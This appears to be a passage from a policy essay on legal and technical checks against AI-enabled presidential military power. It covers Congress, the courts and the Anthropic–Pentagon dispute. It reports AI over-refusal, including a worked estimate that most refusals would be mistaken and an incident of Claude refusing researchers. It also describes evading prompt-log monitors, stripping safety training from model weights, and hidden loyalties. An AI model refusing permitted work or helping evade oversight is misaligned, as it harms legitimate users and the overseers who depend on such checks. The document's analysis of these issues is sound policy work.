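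Exposure does not guarantee that anyone will object. Stuxnet, software that the United States reportedly developed with Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges by early 2010. *The New York Times* described the operation in June 2012 and reported that Barack Obama had ordered it accelerated. There was no serious backlash, and Americans re-elected him five months later. The attack had killed nobody and had slowed a nuclear programme that most Americans feared, so the case is evidence only of the public's tolerance for a very limited use of force.

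Legislators may also be unaware that a weapon exists. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive technology in special access programmes, some of which the defence secretary can give "waived" status. According to Patell and Guest, information about a waived programme goes only to the chair and senior opposition member of each defence and intelligence committee, and to two of the committee's staff. They expect such programmes to include new weapons that AI has helped to design. Ending waived status for those weapons would reassure rivals that more people were watching, but it could also alert them that the weapons were coming. Patell and Guest also suggest setting a fixed deadline for late reports and notifying more committees when a covert action amounts to a use of force.

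Even an open military operation can begin before Congress hears of it. In January 2026 American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The administration informed congressional leaders only after the raid had started. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said advance notice would have endangered the mission.

### Secret decisions that rest on opaque AI

A legislator who does receive a full briefing may still be unable to judge it. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, calls this problem the "double black box". In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she describes national security decisions as one black box, because secrecy hides them from nearly everyone outside the executive branch, and AI systems as another, because the officials who use them often cannot tell why a system made a recommendation.

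If an AI system predicted that a rival would attack within a week, or that an American first strike would almost certainly succeed, a member of the Gang of Eight could ask officials for their reasons. The officials might have little to offer besides the prediction and the system's past record, and there would be no such record for a kind of war that nobody has fought.

The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* gives an older example of a claim that Congress could not check. In August 1964 the White House wrongly reported that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, and Congress gave Lyndon Johnson open-ended authority to use force. Congress would probably have given him less if more officials and legislators had known the truth. Investigators could eventually compare the claim with naval records and the crews' memories, but they would find it harder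 to work out why a neural network had raised a false alarm.

*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) reviews the book in which Deeks develops the argument. Legislators may not learn that AI helped to write an intelligence report or caused a weapon to fail, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a system, especially if a contractor trained it. Automated cyber tools could also draw the country into a conflict that no one decided to start. Many legislators may not want to look closely, since both parties regard AI as essential to competition with China.

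Deeks proposes a law on high-risk national security AI, modelled partly on the covert action statute. It would restrict certain uses, require reports to Congress and keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Patel supports more reporting but sees a difficulty in following that statute. A covert action is a discrete operation, whereas a system that helps to run a battlefield runs continuously and produces a huge number of outputs. Congress would have to define which outputs it wanted reported, and its members might lack the expertise to understand them.

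Automation could help investigators in one respect, because a computer can record every request officials make and every answer they receive, while officials can forget or deny what they said in a meeting. If the agency had to keep these logs and let someone outside see them, investigators could find out who asked a model to plan an attack, though not how the model reached its conclusions.

Deeks also hopes that allies and technology companies will act as checks, because the government needs their information and expertise. Patel doubts this, since AI companies have pressed for military use of their products and warned against regulation. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is at least a partial exception.

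### Why judges rarely rule on wars

Unlike a committee of eight, courts can order officials to produce documents and to stop what they are doing. But an American judge will hear a case only if the person bringing it has standing, meaning that the defendant caused them a concrete injury that a ruling could remedy. A voter does not have standing merely because they think a war is illegal.

Legislators usually fail this test too. In *Campbell v. Clinton*, members of the House argued that Bill Clinton had broken the law by bombing Yugoslavia in 1999 without Congress's approval. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in February 2000, eight months after the bombing ended. It reasoned that Congress had ample means to stop the war itself, such as passing a law or refusing the money. In practice, opponents of a war must either win two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto or use a spending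 bill the president needs as leverage.

Judges also refuse to decide "political questions", meaning those they believe the Constitution leaves to the elected branches or those they have no legal standard for deciding. In 2010 Nasser al-Aulaqi asked a court to stop the government from killing his son Anwar, an American citizen in Yemen whom it accused of planning attacks for al-Qaeda. The judge ruled that the father had no standing to sue and that the decision to use force against someone abroad was, in these circumstances, a political question. An American drone killed Anwar the following year.

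The government also invoked the state secrets privilege in that case, which lets it withhold evidence whose release would endanger national security. The judge did not need to consider that defence. The Supreme Court accepted the privilege in 1953, when the widows of three civilians who had died in a bomber crash asked for the accident report. The justices let the air force withhold the report, though they had not read it. The report, which became public decades later, described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment on board. A government could use the same privilege to avoid explaining why an AI system had chosen a target.

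In a very different case in 1952, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that President Harry Truman had no power to seize most of the country's steel mills, and he gave them back at once. He had seized them to prevent a strike, saying that the army needed steel for the Korean War. The owners had an obvious injury, the seizure had taken place at home, and Congress had earlier declined to grant presidents this power. The ruling did not affect the war, which Congress had never formally authorised.

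The threat of prosecution is also weak. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity for acts within their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for their other official acts. Command of the armed forces is probably one of those core powers, although the Court did not settle exactly what that power covers. Subordinates have no such immunity, but a president can pardon them for federal crimes.

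### Rulings on presidential power in 2025 and 2026

Judges have ruled against Trump several times since he returned to office. His clearest defeat came in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Trump had declared national emergencies over drugs and trade deficits and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) to impose tariffs on nearly every country. For a time, most Chinese goods faced a total rate of 145%. Small businesses and 12 states sued, and on 20 February 2026 the Court ruled six to three that the act does not authorise tariffs. Three of the six justices added that, even in emergencies and foreign affairs, a president must show that Congress clearly granted him so large a power.

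The Supreme Court did not strike down the tariffs until the first of them were a year old. SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) reports that the government kept collecting them while the case continued. They had raised over $130 billion, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, and the administration imposed replacement tariffs under another law within hours of the ruling.

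The ruling is also a poor guide to a dispute over war. The government admitted that presidents have no power of their own to impose tariffs in peacetime, and an analysis in Lawfare treats this as the foundation of the decision. The justices therefore only had to interpret a statute. A president who attacked another country would claim constitutional authority as commander-in-chief.

The Court's ruling also would not prevent a president from denying technology to a rival. IEEPA expressly lets him block or prohibit exports and transactions in foreign property, and the Court left those powers intact. A president may therefore be able to ban Chinese goods under the act even though he cannot tax them under it.

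A judge in New York made a similar distinction in November 2026. Trump had imposed sanctions on three judges of the International Criminal Court after it issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders, and the three challenged the order he used. JNS's *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions* reports that Judge Jesse Furman upheld the order under emergency powers law. He called the sanctions a sharp break with American tradition but said that he was "not free to second-guess" it. He allowed the three judges to pursue their claim that Rubio had acted arbitrarily. On the same day, Furman barred the government from punishing Americans who support the court through speech, such as by sending it evidence. Common Dreams' *'Landmark' Ruling Bars Trump From Punishing Americans Who Work With ICC* explains that he based this ruling on the First Amendment and extended it beyond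 the groups that had sued.

Trump's other defeats concerned people inside the United States. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused, by six votes to three, to let him deploy the National Guard in Chicago while a lawsuit over the deployment continued. In June 2026 it struck down his order denying citizenship to the American-born children of parents who were in the country illegally or temporarily. He issued a narrower order in August, and by late November two judges had blocked that too, according to Freedom Bunker's *Obama Judge Torpedoes Trump’s Birthright Do-Over* (2026).

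A court order can still arrive too late to stop an operation already under way. In March 2025 a judge told the government to turn back planes carrying Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador, but they flew on. The Supreme Court later cancelled his order because the detainees had sued in the wrong place. It also ruled that people facing deportation under the wartime law the government had used must get notice and a chance to challenge their removal, but this did not bring back the people on the planes.

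### The lawsuits over Iran

Opponents of the war with Iran went to court after failing to stop it in Congress. Hurowitz (2026), in *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump’s Iran War*, describes a suit filed on 24 September by NIAC Action, an Iranian-American advocacy group. To show an injury, the suit relies on members whose relatives in Iran have died, been wounded or lost their homes. Scripps News' *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval* reports that the group asked for a declaration that the war is unlawful and did not initially seek an order to stop it. Truthout's *Iranian American Organization Sues Trump to Demand End to War on Iran* says the suit also asks the court to halt the fighting. No ruling had been reported by early December.

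The case has little chance if judges follow their usual practice, because the injuries were to relatives abroad. Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* summarises a discussion in May at which legal experts thought a member of the armed forces would be the strongest plaintiff. Army captain Nathan Smith had earlier challenged the war against Islamic State, but in 2016 a judge held that he lacked standing and had raised political questions. His appeal lapsed after he left the army.

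The government has made a ruling somewhat easier this time by telling Congress in writing that hostilities with Iran began on 28 February, so a judge would not have to work out when they started. The blockade might also give someone a more concrete injury to sue over. In 1863 the Supreme Court heard complaints from shipowners whose vessels the navy had seized during Abraham Lincoln's blockade of the Confederacy, and it upheld the blockade five to four. Owners could bring a similar case if the United States seized ships bound for Iran and asked an American court for title to them. As of the discussion in May, the government had avoided doing so.

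A suit by Congress itself would be harder to dismiss than one by individual members. In 1990, 54 legislators sued to stop the first war with Iraq, and the judge said he might have heard the case if a majority of Congress had brought it. In July 2026, Gregory Meeks introduced a resolution to make the House sue over Iran, a step supporters urged in Common Dreams' *'We Are in a Constitutional Crisis'*. Democrats will have the votes to pass such a measure from January. They could cite an appeals court's 2020 decision letting the House sue over Trump's spending on a border wall, although the Supreme Court vacated that decision after he left office.

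### Where a court order could matter

The courts have mostly bound presidents when someone at home has lost money, property or liberty, but they have occasionally gone further. In 1804 the Supreme Court made a naval captain pay damages for capturing a ship that Congress had not allowed him to seize, even though he was following the president's instructions. In 2008 it gave prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, on a base that the United States fully controls, the right to challenge their detention. But no court order has stopped a president from fighting a war abroad. In July 1973, in *Holtzman v. Schlesinger*, a federal judge in New York ordered an end to the bombing of Cambodia. Higher courts suspended his order and then reversed it, and the bombing continued until the cut-off date that Congress had set.

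Courts could therefore do more to restrain a president while he was acquiring the means of domination than once he was using them. If he seized an AI company's models or data centres for an attack, the owners could sue the same day, as the steel companies did when Truman seized their mills in 1952. A judge ruled against Truman three weeks later, and the Supreme Court did so five weeks after that, though he kept the mills in the meantime. A president today would have a stronger defence if a statute allowed the seizure. He might rely on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' orders, but that is a narrower power than taking the company over.

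A company that cooperated would have no reason to sue, and if a president used only the government's own systems, no American would have an injury to sue over. Foreigners abroad would have the most to lose, but the Supreme Court said in 2020 that they have no rights under the US Constitution.

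## Whether the checks can be rebuilt as governments and armies automate

Voters, legislators and judges lose influence when a few people can carry out an attack quickly and in secret. Congress could restore some of that influence by rewriting laws. Other checks are lost when machines replace people who might have refused an order. To restore those, either the machines or the companies that make them would have to refuse instead.

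### Giving Congress earlier warning

Patell and Guest suggest a law that would require the president to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state. Several attempts to revise or replace the War Powers Resolution have failed, including bills from 2014, 2021 and 2023. A law that only requires consultation may be easier to pass than one that gives Congress much more power over starting wars, or one that also covers arms exports and national emergencies, as the 2021 bill did.

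The law would need a definition of force that covers short, automated attacks, which the 2014 bill might have missed. A definition based on damage would work better because it could cover any operation meant to disable another state's nuclear forces, government or power supply, however short and whether people or machines carried it out. A president would then find it harder to launch a disarming strike or a large cyberattack without telling anyone in Congress first.

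A president who has to consult Congress can still ignore its advice or claim there was no time to ask. He is also unlikely to sign a bill that limits his own power, so its supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto, or would have to attach the limits to a spending bill he needs. They probably have the best chance of passing it well before a decisive advantage is within reach, while neither party knows whose president it would restrain.

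Patell and Guest suggest setting a fixed deadline for late reports on covert action and ending the 180-day renewals that let a president keep an operation from most members of the intelligence committees. These changes would help most against long campaigns, such as years of sabotage. They would do little about a one-day cyberattack, which would be over before even a 48-hour deadline, so legislators would need advance notice to have time to object.

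Telling more people about an operation makes leaks more likely, as presidents will point out, and a leak could ruin an operation that most legislators would support. But the fear of a leak also discourages a president from approving an operation that most of them would oppose.

Either the Pentagon or Congress could end the "waived" status that hides some secret programmes from most legislators, at least for weapons that AI helped to create. More legislators would then know about a first-strike weapon before a president could use it. Announcing the change might alarm rivals, but Patell and Guest think it would be only weak evidence that a decisive weapon was coming. The rule's scope may be a harder problem, because once engineers use AI for nearly all their design work, the rule will cover nearly every secret weapon and the Pentagon will ask for exceptions.

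A president could act without Congress by adopting a policy against first strikes or by appointing officials with a record of caution about using force. The next president could reverse either decision.

### AI tools for overseers

Extra reports do not help legislators who have no time to read them. A congressional intelligence committee has a few dozen staff, while an automated agency could produce millions of records a day. The committee could use AI to search the records.

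Some of the records needed for oversight already exist. The government version of Anthropic's Claude records a risk score for users' prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic cannot see the scores. Congress could open such records to inspectors or to committee staff with security clearances. Patell and Guest propose related rules for the agencies, including audits if anyone removes a model's safeguards, minimal access to the unrestricted version, and a public procedure for changing a model's rules.

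Suppose an agency sends its models a million requests a day and the committee's software flags one in 10,000. The staff would have a manageable 100 requests to read each day. If five of the million concerned an undisclosed attack and the software had an 80% chance of catching each, the chance of catching at least one would be over 99.9%. But it would fall to 80% if officials had worded all five in the same misleading way, so that the software either caught them all or missed them all.

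Such tools would be most useful against covert and cyber operations, whose planners may leave traces for weeks before an attack. But a committee cannot search records it does not know about, and officials who wanted to hide a plan could use a separate system that kept no log. The committee might also have to buy its software from one of the agency's suppliers, in which case the committee and the agency could have the same blind spots.

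### AI systems that refuse orders

Developers write documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, that describe how they want their models to behave. They then train the models to comply, for example by having people rate a model's answers and rewarding the kinds of answer they prefer. In 2025 O'Keefe and others proposed law-following AI, systems that refuse to break the law even when their operators tell them to. Anthropic's 2026 constitution notes that power grabs have historically needed many people's cooperation. If AI systems took over those people's work, systems that refused to take part could replace some of the protection that soldiers and officials now provide.

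An AI system that follows the law would be most useful against a coup at home, which is plainly illegal. American law is much looser about what the government does abroad. Such a system could lawfully help with an ultimatum, a covert action properly approved by the president, or a ban on chip exports, because none of these requires a vote in Congress.

The system ought to refuse an unauthorised first strike, but the president's lawyers would say that the strike was defensive. If the system accepted every opinion they wrote, it would not restrain him. If it overruled them, it would be using a private company's rules to settle a constitutional question that American judges usually decline to settle.

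A rule about sovereignty would cover more than a rule about domestic law. Patell and Guest point out that the United States has promised to respect other countries' sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, a 1972 joint statement with China. Developers could put the same principle into their models' specifications, so that the models would refuse to help conquer or cripple another state. This could hinder first strikes, cyberattacks and perhaps ultimatums. It would probably not affect export controls, since refusing to sell chips to a country doesn't violate its sovereignty.

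In a modest version, officials could get around the rule fairly easily, and it would mainly serve to signal American intentions. In the most ambitious version, every American system would always refuse, so the government could not use its AI to destroy another state even if it wanted to. Patell and Guest doubt this is achievable. Users can already get models to do things their developers tried to prevent. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can undo much of its safety training for little money. A foreign government would therefore have to check that nobody had altered the known models and that no secret data centre was running others.

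A model that refused to plan an attack might still help with research that made one possible. Better sensors, for example, could improve both weather forecasts and the search for submarines. The model might also help build a successor that would not refuse. Developers could try to make each generation refuse to build an unrestricted one, but they might then be unable to correct a mistaken rule. Someone could also use the same technique to make a malicious rule permanent, including the kind of hidden loyalty that Forethought fears.

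Mistaken refusals are a more ordinary problem. Suppose an army makes a million requests a year, ten of which are unlawful. A model that refused 90% of the unlawful requests and 0.1% of the lawful ones would make nine correct refusals and about 1,000 mistaken ones. More than 99% of its refusals would be mistakes, and some might endanger soldiers. Officers would have good reason to ask for a model without the rule. A developer could reduce the damage by applying the rule only to a few very serious actions and sending doubtful cases to a human lawyer, although the lawyer would probably work for the same government.

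Governments can get such a model if a developer is willing to make one. Anthropic already supplied the Pentagon with a version of Claude that had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has begun to deploy advanced models tuned for military use.

Engineers could also build limits into weapons. Patell and Guest discuss Eric Drexler's 1980s idea of "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Many nuclear weapons have locks that prevent unauthorised use, which is a partial precedent, but an active shield would have to restrain the whole government and not just a rogue officer. Its designers would need to define an attack in terms that sensors could detect and officials could not fake. Even an imperfect shield might reassure a rival if it made a first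 strike likely to fail, but it would not limit the country's older weapons.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The clearest test so far of a company's power to refuse began with the contract Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

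In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

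At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon gave itself six months to phase Claude out.

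Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, made the Pentagon's case in a four-page memorandum, writing that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation and that it wanted a say in operational decisions. He later said that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic had expected officials to call for permission in real time if they needed an exception to its limits. He also said that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

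Hegseth argued more generally that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide what the armed forces do. This objection is serious because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a company that could block a conquest could also block the defence of an ally. Another company might set conditions to protect its sales in China. Anthropic cannot claim a clear public mandate either, since on average Americans in the survey by Jungherr and colleagues did not reject even autonomous killing.

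Anthropic replied that it accepted the Pentagon's authority over military decisions and was declining to provide its product for only two purposes. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors. The objection to unelected companies is weak when the government can easily replace them, but so is the check their refusal provides. The objection would be much stronger against a sole supplier, whose refusal would be effective.

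The phrase "all lawful uses" raises a similar problem, because government lawyers would usually judge what was lawful, especially in secret operations that no court reviews. If Congress banned particular uses, elected officials would make that decision. OpenAI says that it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses and that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

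### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on most points. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. Lin found it undisputed that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. She also noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

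The appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the other designation, partly because it did not want to manage the Pentagon's AI supply during a war. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion in September, said at the hearing in May that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied partly on an incident at an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions. Lin described a similar incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and said that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

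| Question | Judge Lin in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct does the law cover? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the government have to show hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic have a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| What was the result? | A permanent order against the designation and related bans | The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its supply chain |

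The two rulings interpret the laws compatibly, because the laws use different words, but they disagree about the government's motive. The third appeals judge, Karen Henderson, dissented because she thought the second law also required malicious intent. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposes the request. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. No ruling on the request had been reported by early December.

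The September ruling also matters for AI systems that refuse orders. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority concluded that the way Anthropic had trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. Model constitutions work through this kind of training. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* adds that the government might use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. If the ruling stands, a developer could still train a model to respect sovereignty, but it might lose its military customers to one that did not.

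### What the refusal achieved

Pentagon officials kept using Claude in the war with Iran while they prepared to replace it. On 11 September, Vincent reported that they expected to have moved all their classified AI work to other models by October, about seven months after Trump's order. The American lead over China is roughly that long, so the government could lose much of it if it had to wait a similar time for a model it did not yet have. In this case, though, it had Claude throughout the transition, and other suppliers were available.

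Anthropic's two restrictions would not have prevented most forms of domination. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations, and the restriction on mass surveillance protected only Americans. The restriction on autonomous killing could have hindered an occupation run by machines if every other supplier had adopted it too.

The dispute may have influenced other companies. According to principles OpenAI published in July, its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If this is accurate, the Pentagon has accepted limits from OpenAI that look much like the ones it punished Anthropic for. But the exact wording may leave the Pentagon more freedom. In an internal memo that became public in March, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater".

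Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, supported Anthropic in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Engineers could go further and refuse to work on a system meant for conquest. They have leverage while their skills are scarce, but that leverage will shrink as AI does more of the engineering.

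In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and Google let its contract expire. The Pentagon continued the programme with other companies. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025, citing global competition for leadership in AI. Legal protection for engineers who refuse such work, or who report a secret plan to Congress, would reduce the risk they take, but a company could still give the work to someone else.

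### Autocracies and the pressure of rivalry

China's legislature could copy every American reporting rule without restraining Xi Jinping, because its members cannot safely oppose him. Chinese companies are in a similar position. An AI model that follows the law would not help much either if the party decided what the law meant.

Autocratic elites might still want technical safeguards for their own protection. Soviet leaders curbed the secret police after Stalin's death partly because any of them could have been the next victim. A collective leadership could require several of its members to approve any use of AI-controlled weapons, or have rival agencies inspect the models for hidden loyalties. Xi has removed most of the colleagues who might have insisted on such safeguards. Any government could also use active shields, since they do not depend on independent judges or a free press, but foreigners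 would have to inspect the weapons before trusting them.

Democracies might worry about falling behind if they alone adopted these measures. Hegseth's January memorandum, which introduced the "any lawful use" clause, called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" about responsible AI. In October, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reported that Leon Panetta, a former head of the CIA, and other former officials had made the opposite argument, telling the appeals court that Anthropic's position strengthened the American lead in AI.

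Companies with a lead sometimes slow down. Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, reports that Anthropic will add six weeks of safety work to each new model before its main training begins. The company estimates that its Chinese competitors are six to 12 months behind, so each delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Its American rivals are often within a few months of it. The policy lasts until January, when Anthropic will review it, and is meant to make the models safer, not to restrain the government.

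Rivalry can also be a reason to keep some checks. Patell and Guest note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability even when this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war. It did this for its own safety, and a rival that trusts American checks has less reason to attack first.

The pressure to drop a check will depend partly on how much it slows everyday work. A model that wrongly refuses 1,000 requests a year gives officers a constant reason to complain. A duty to consult Congress before a first strike does not slow research, training or ordinary operations, so a government could keep it throughout a race. It would become a burden only when a president wanted to strike, and he would then have to get Congress to repeal it or openly break the law.
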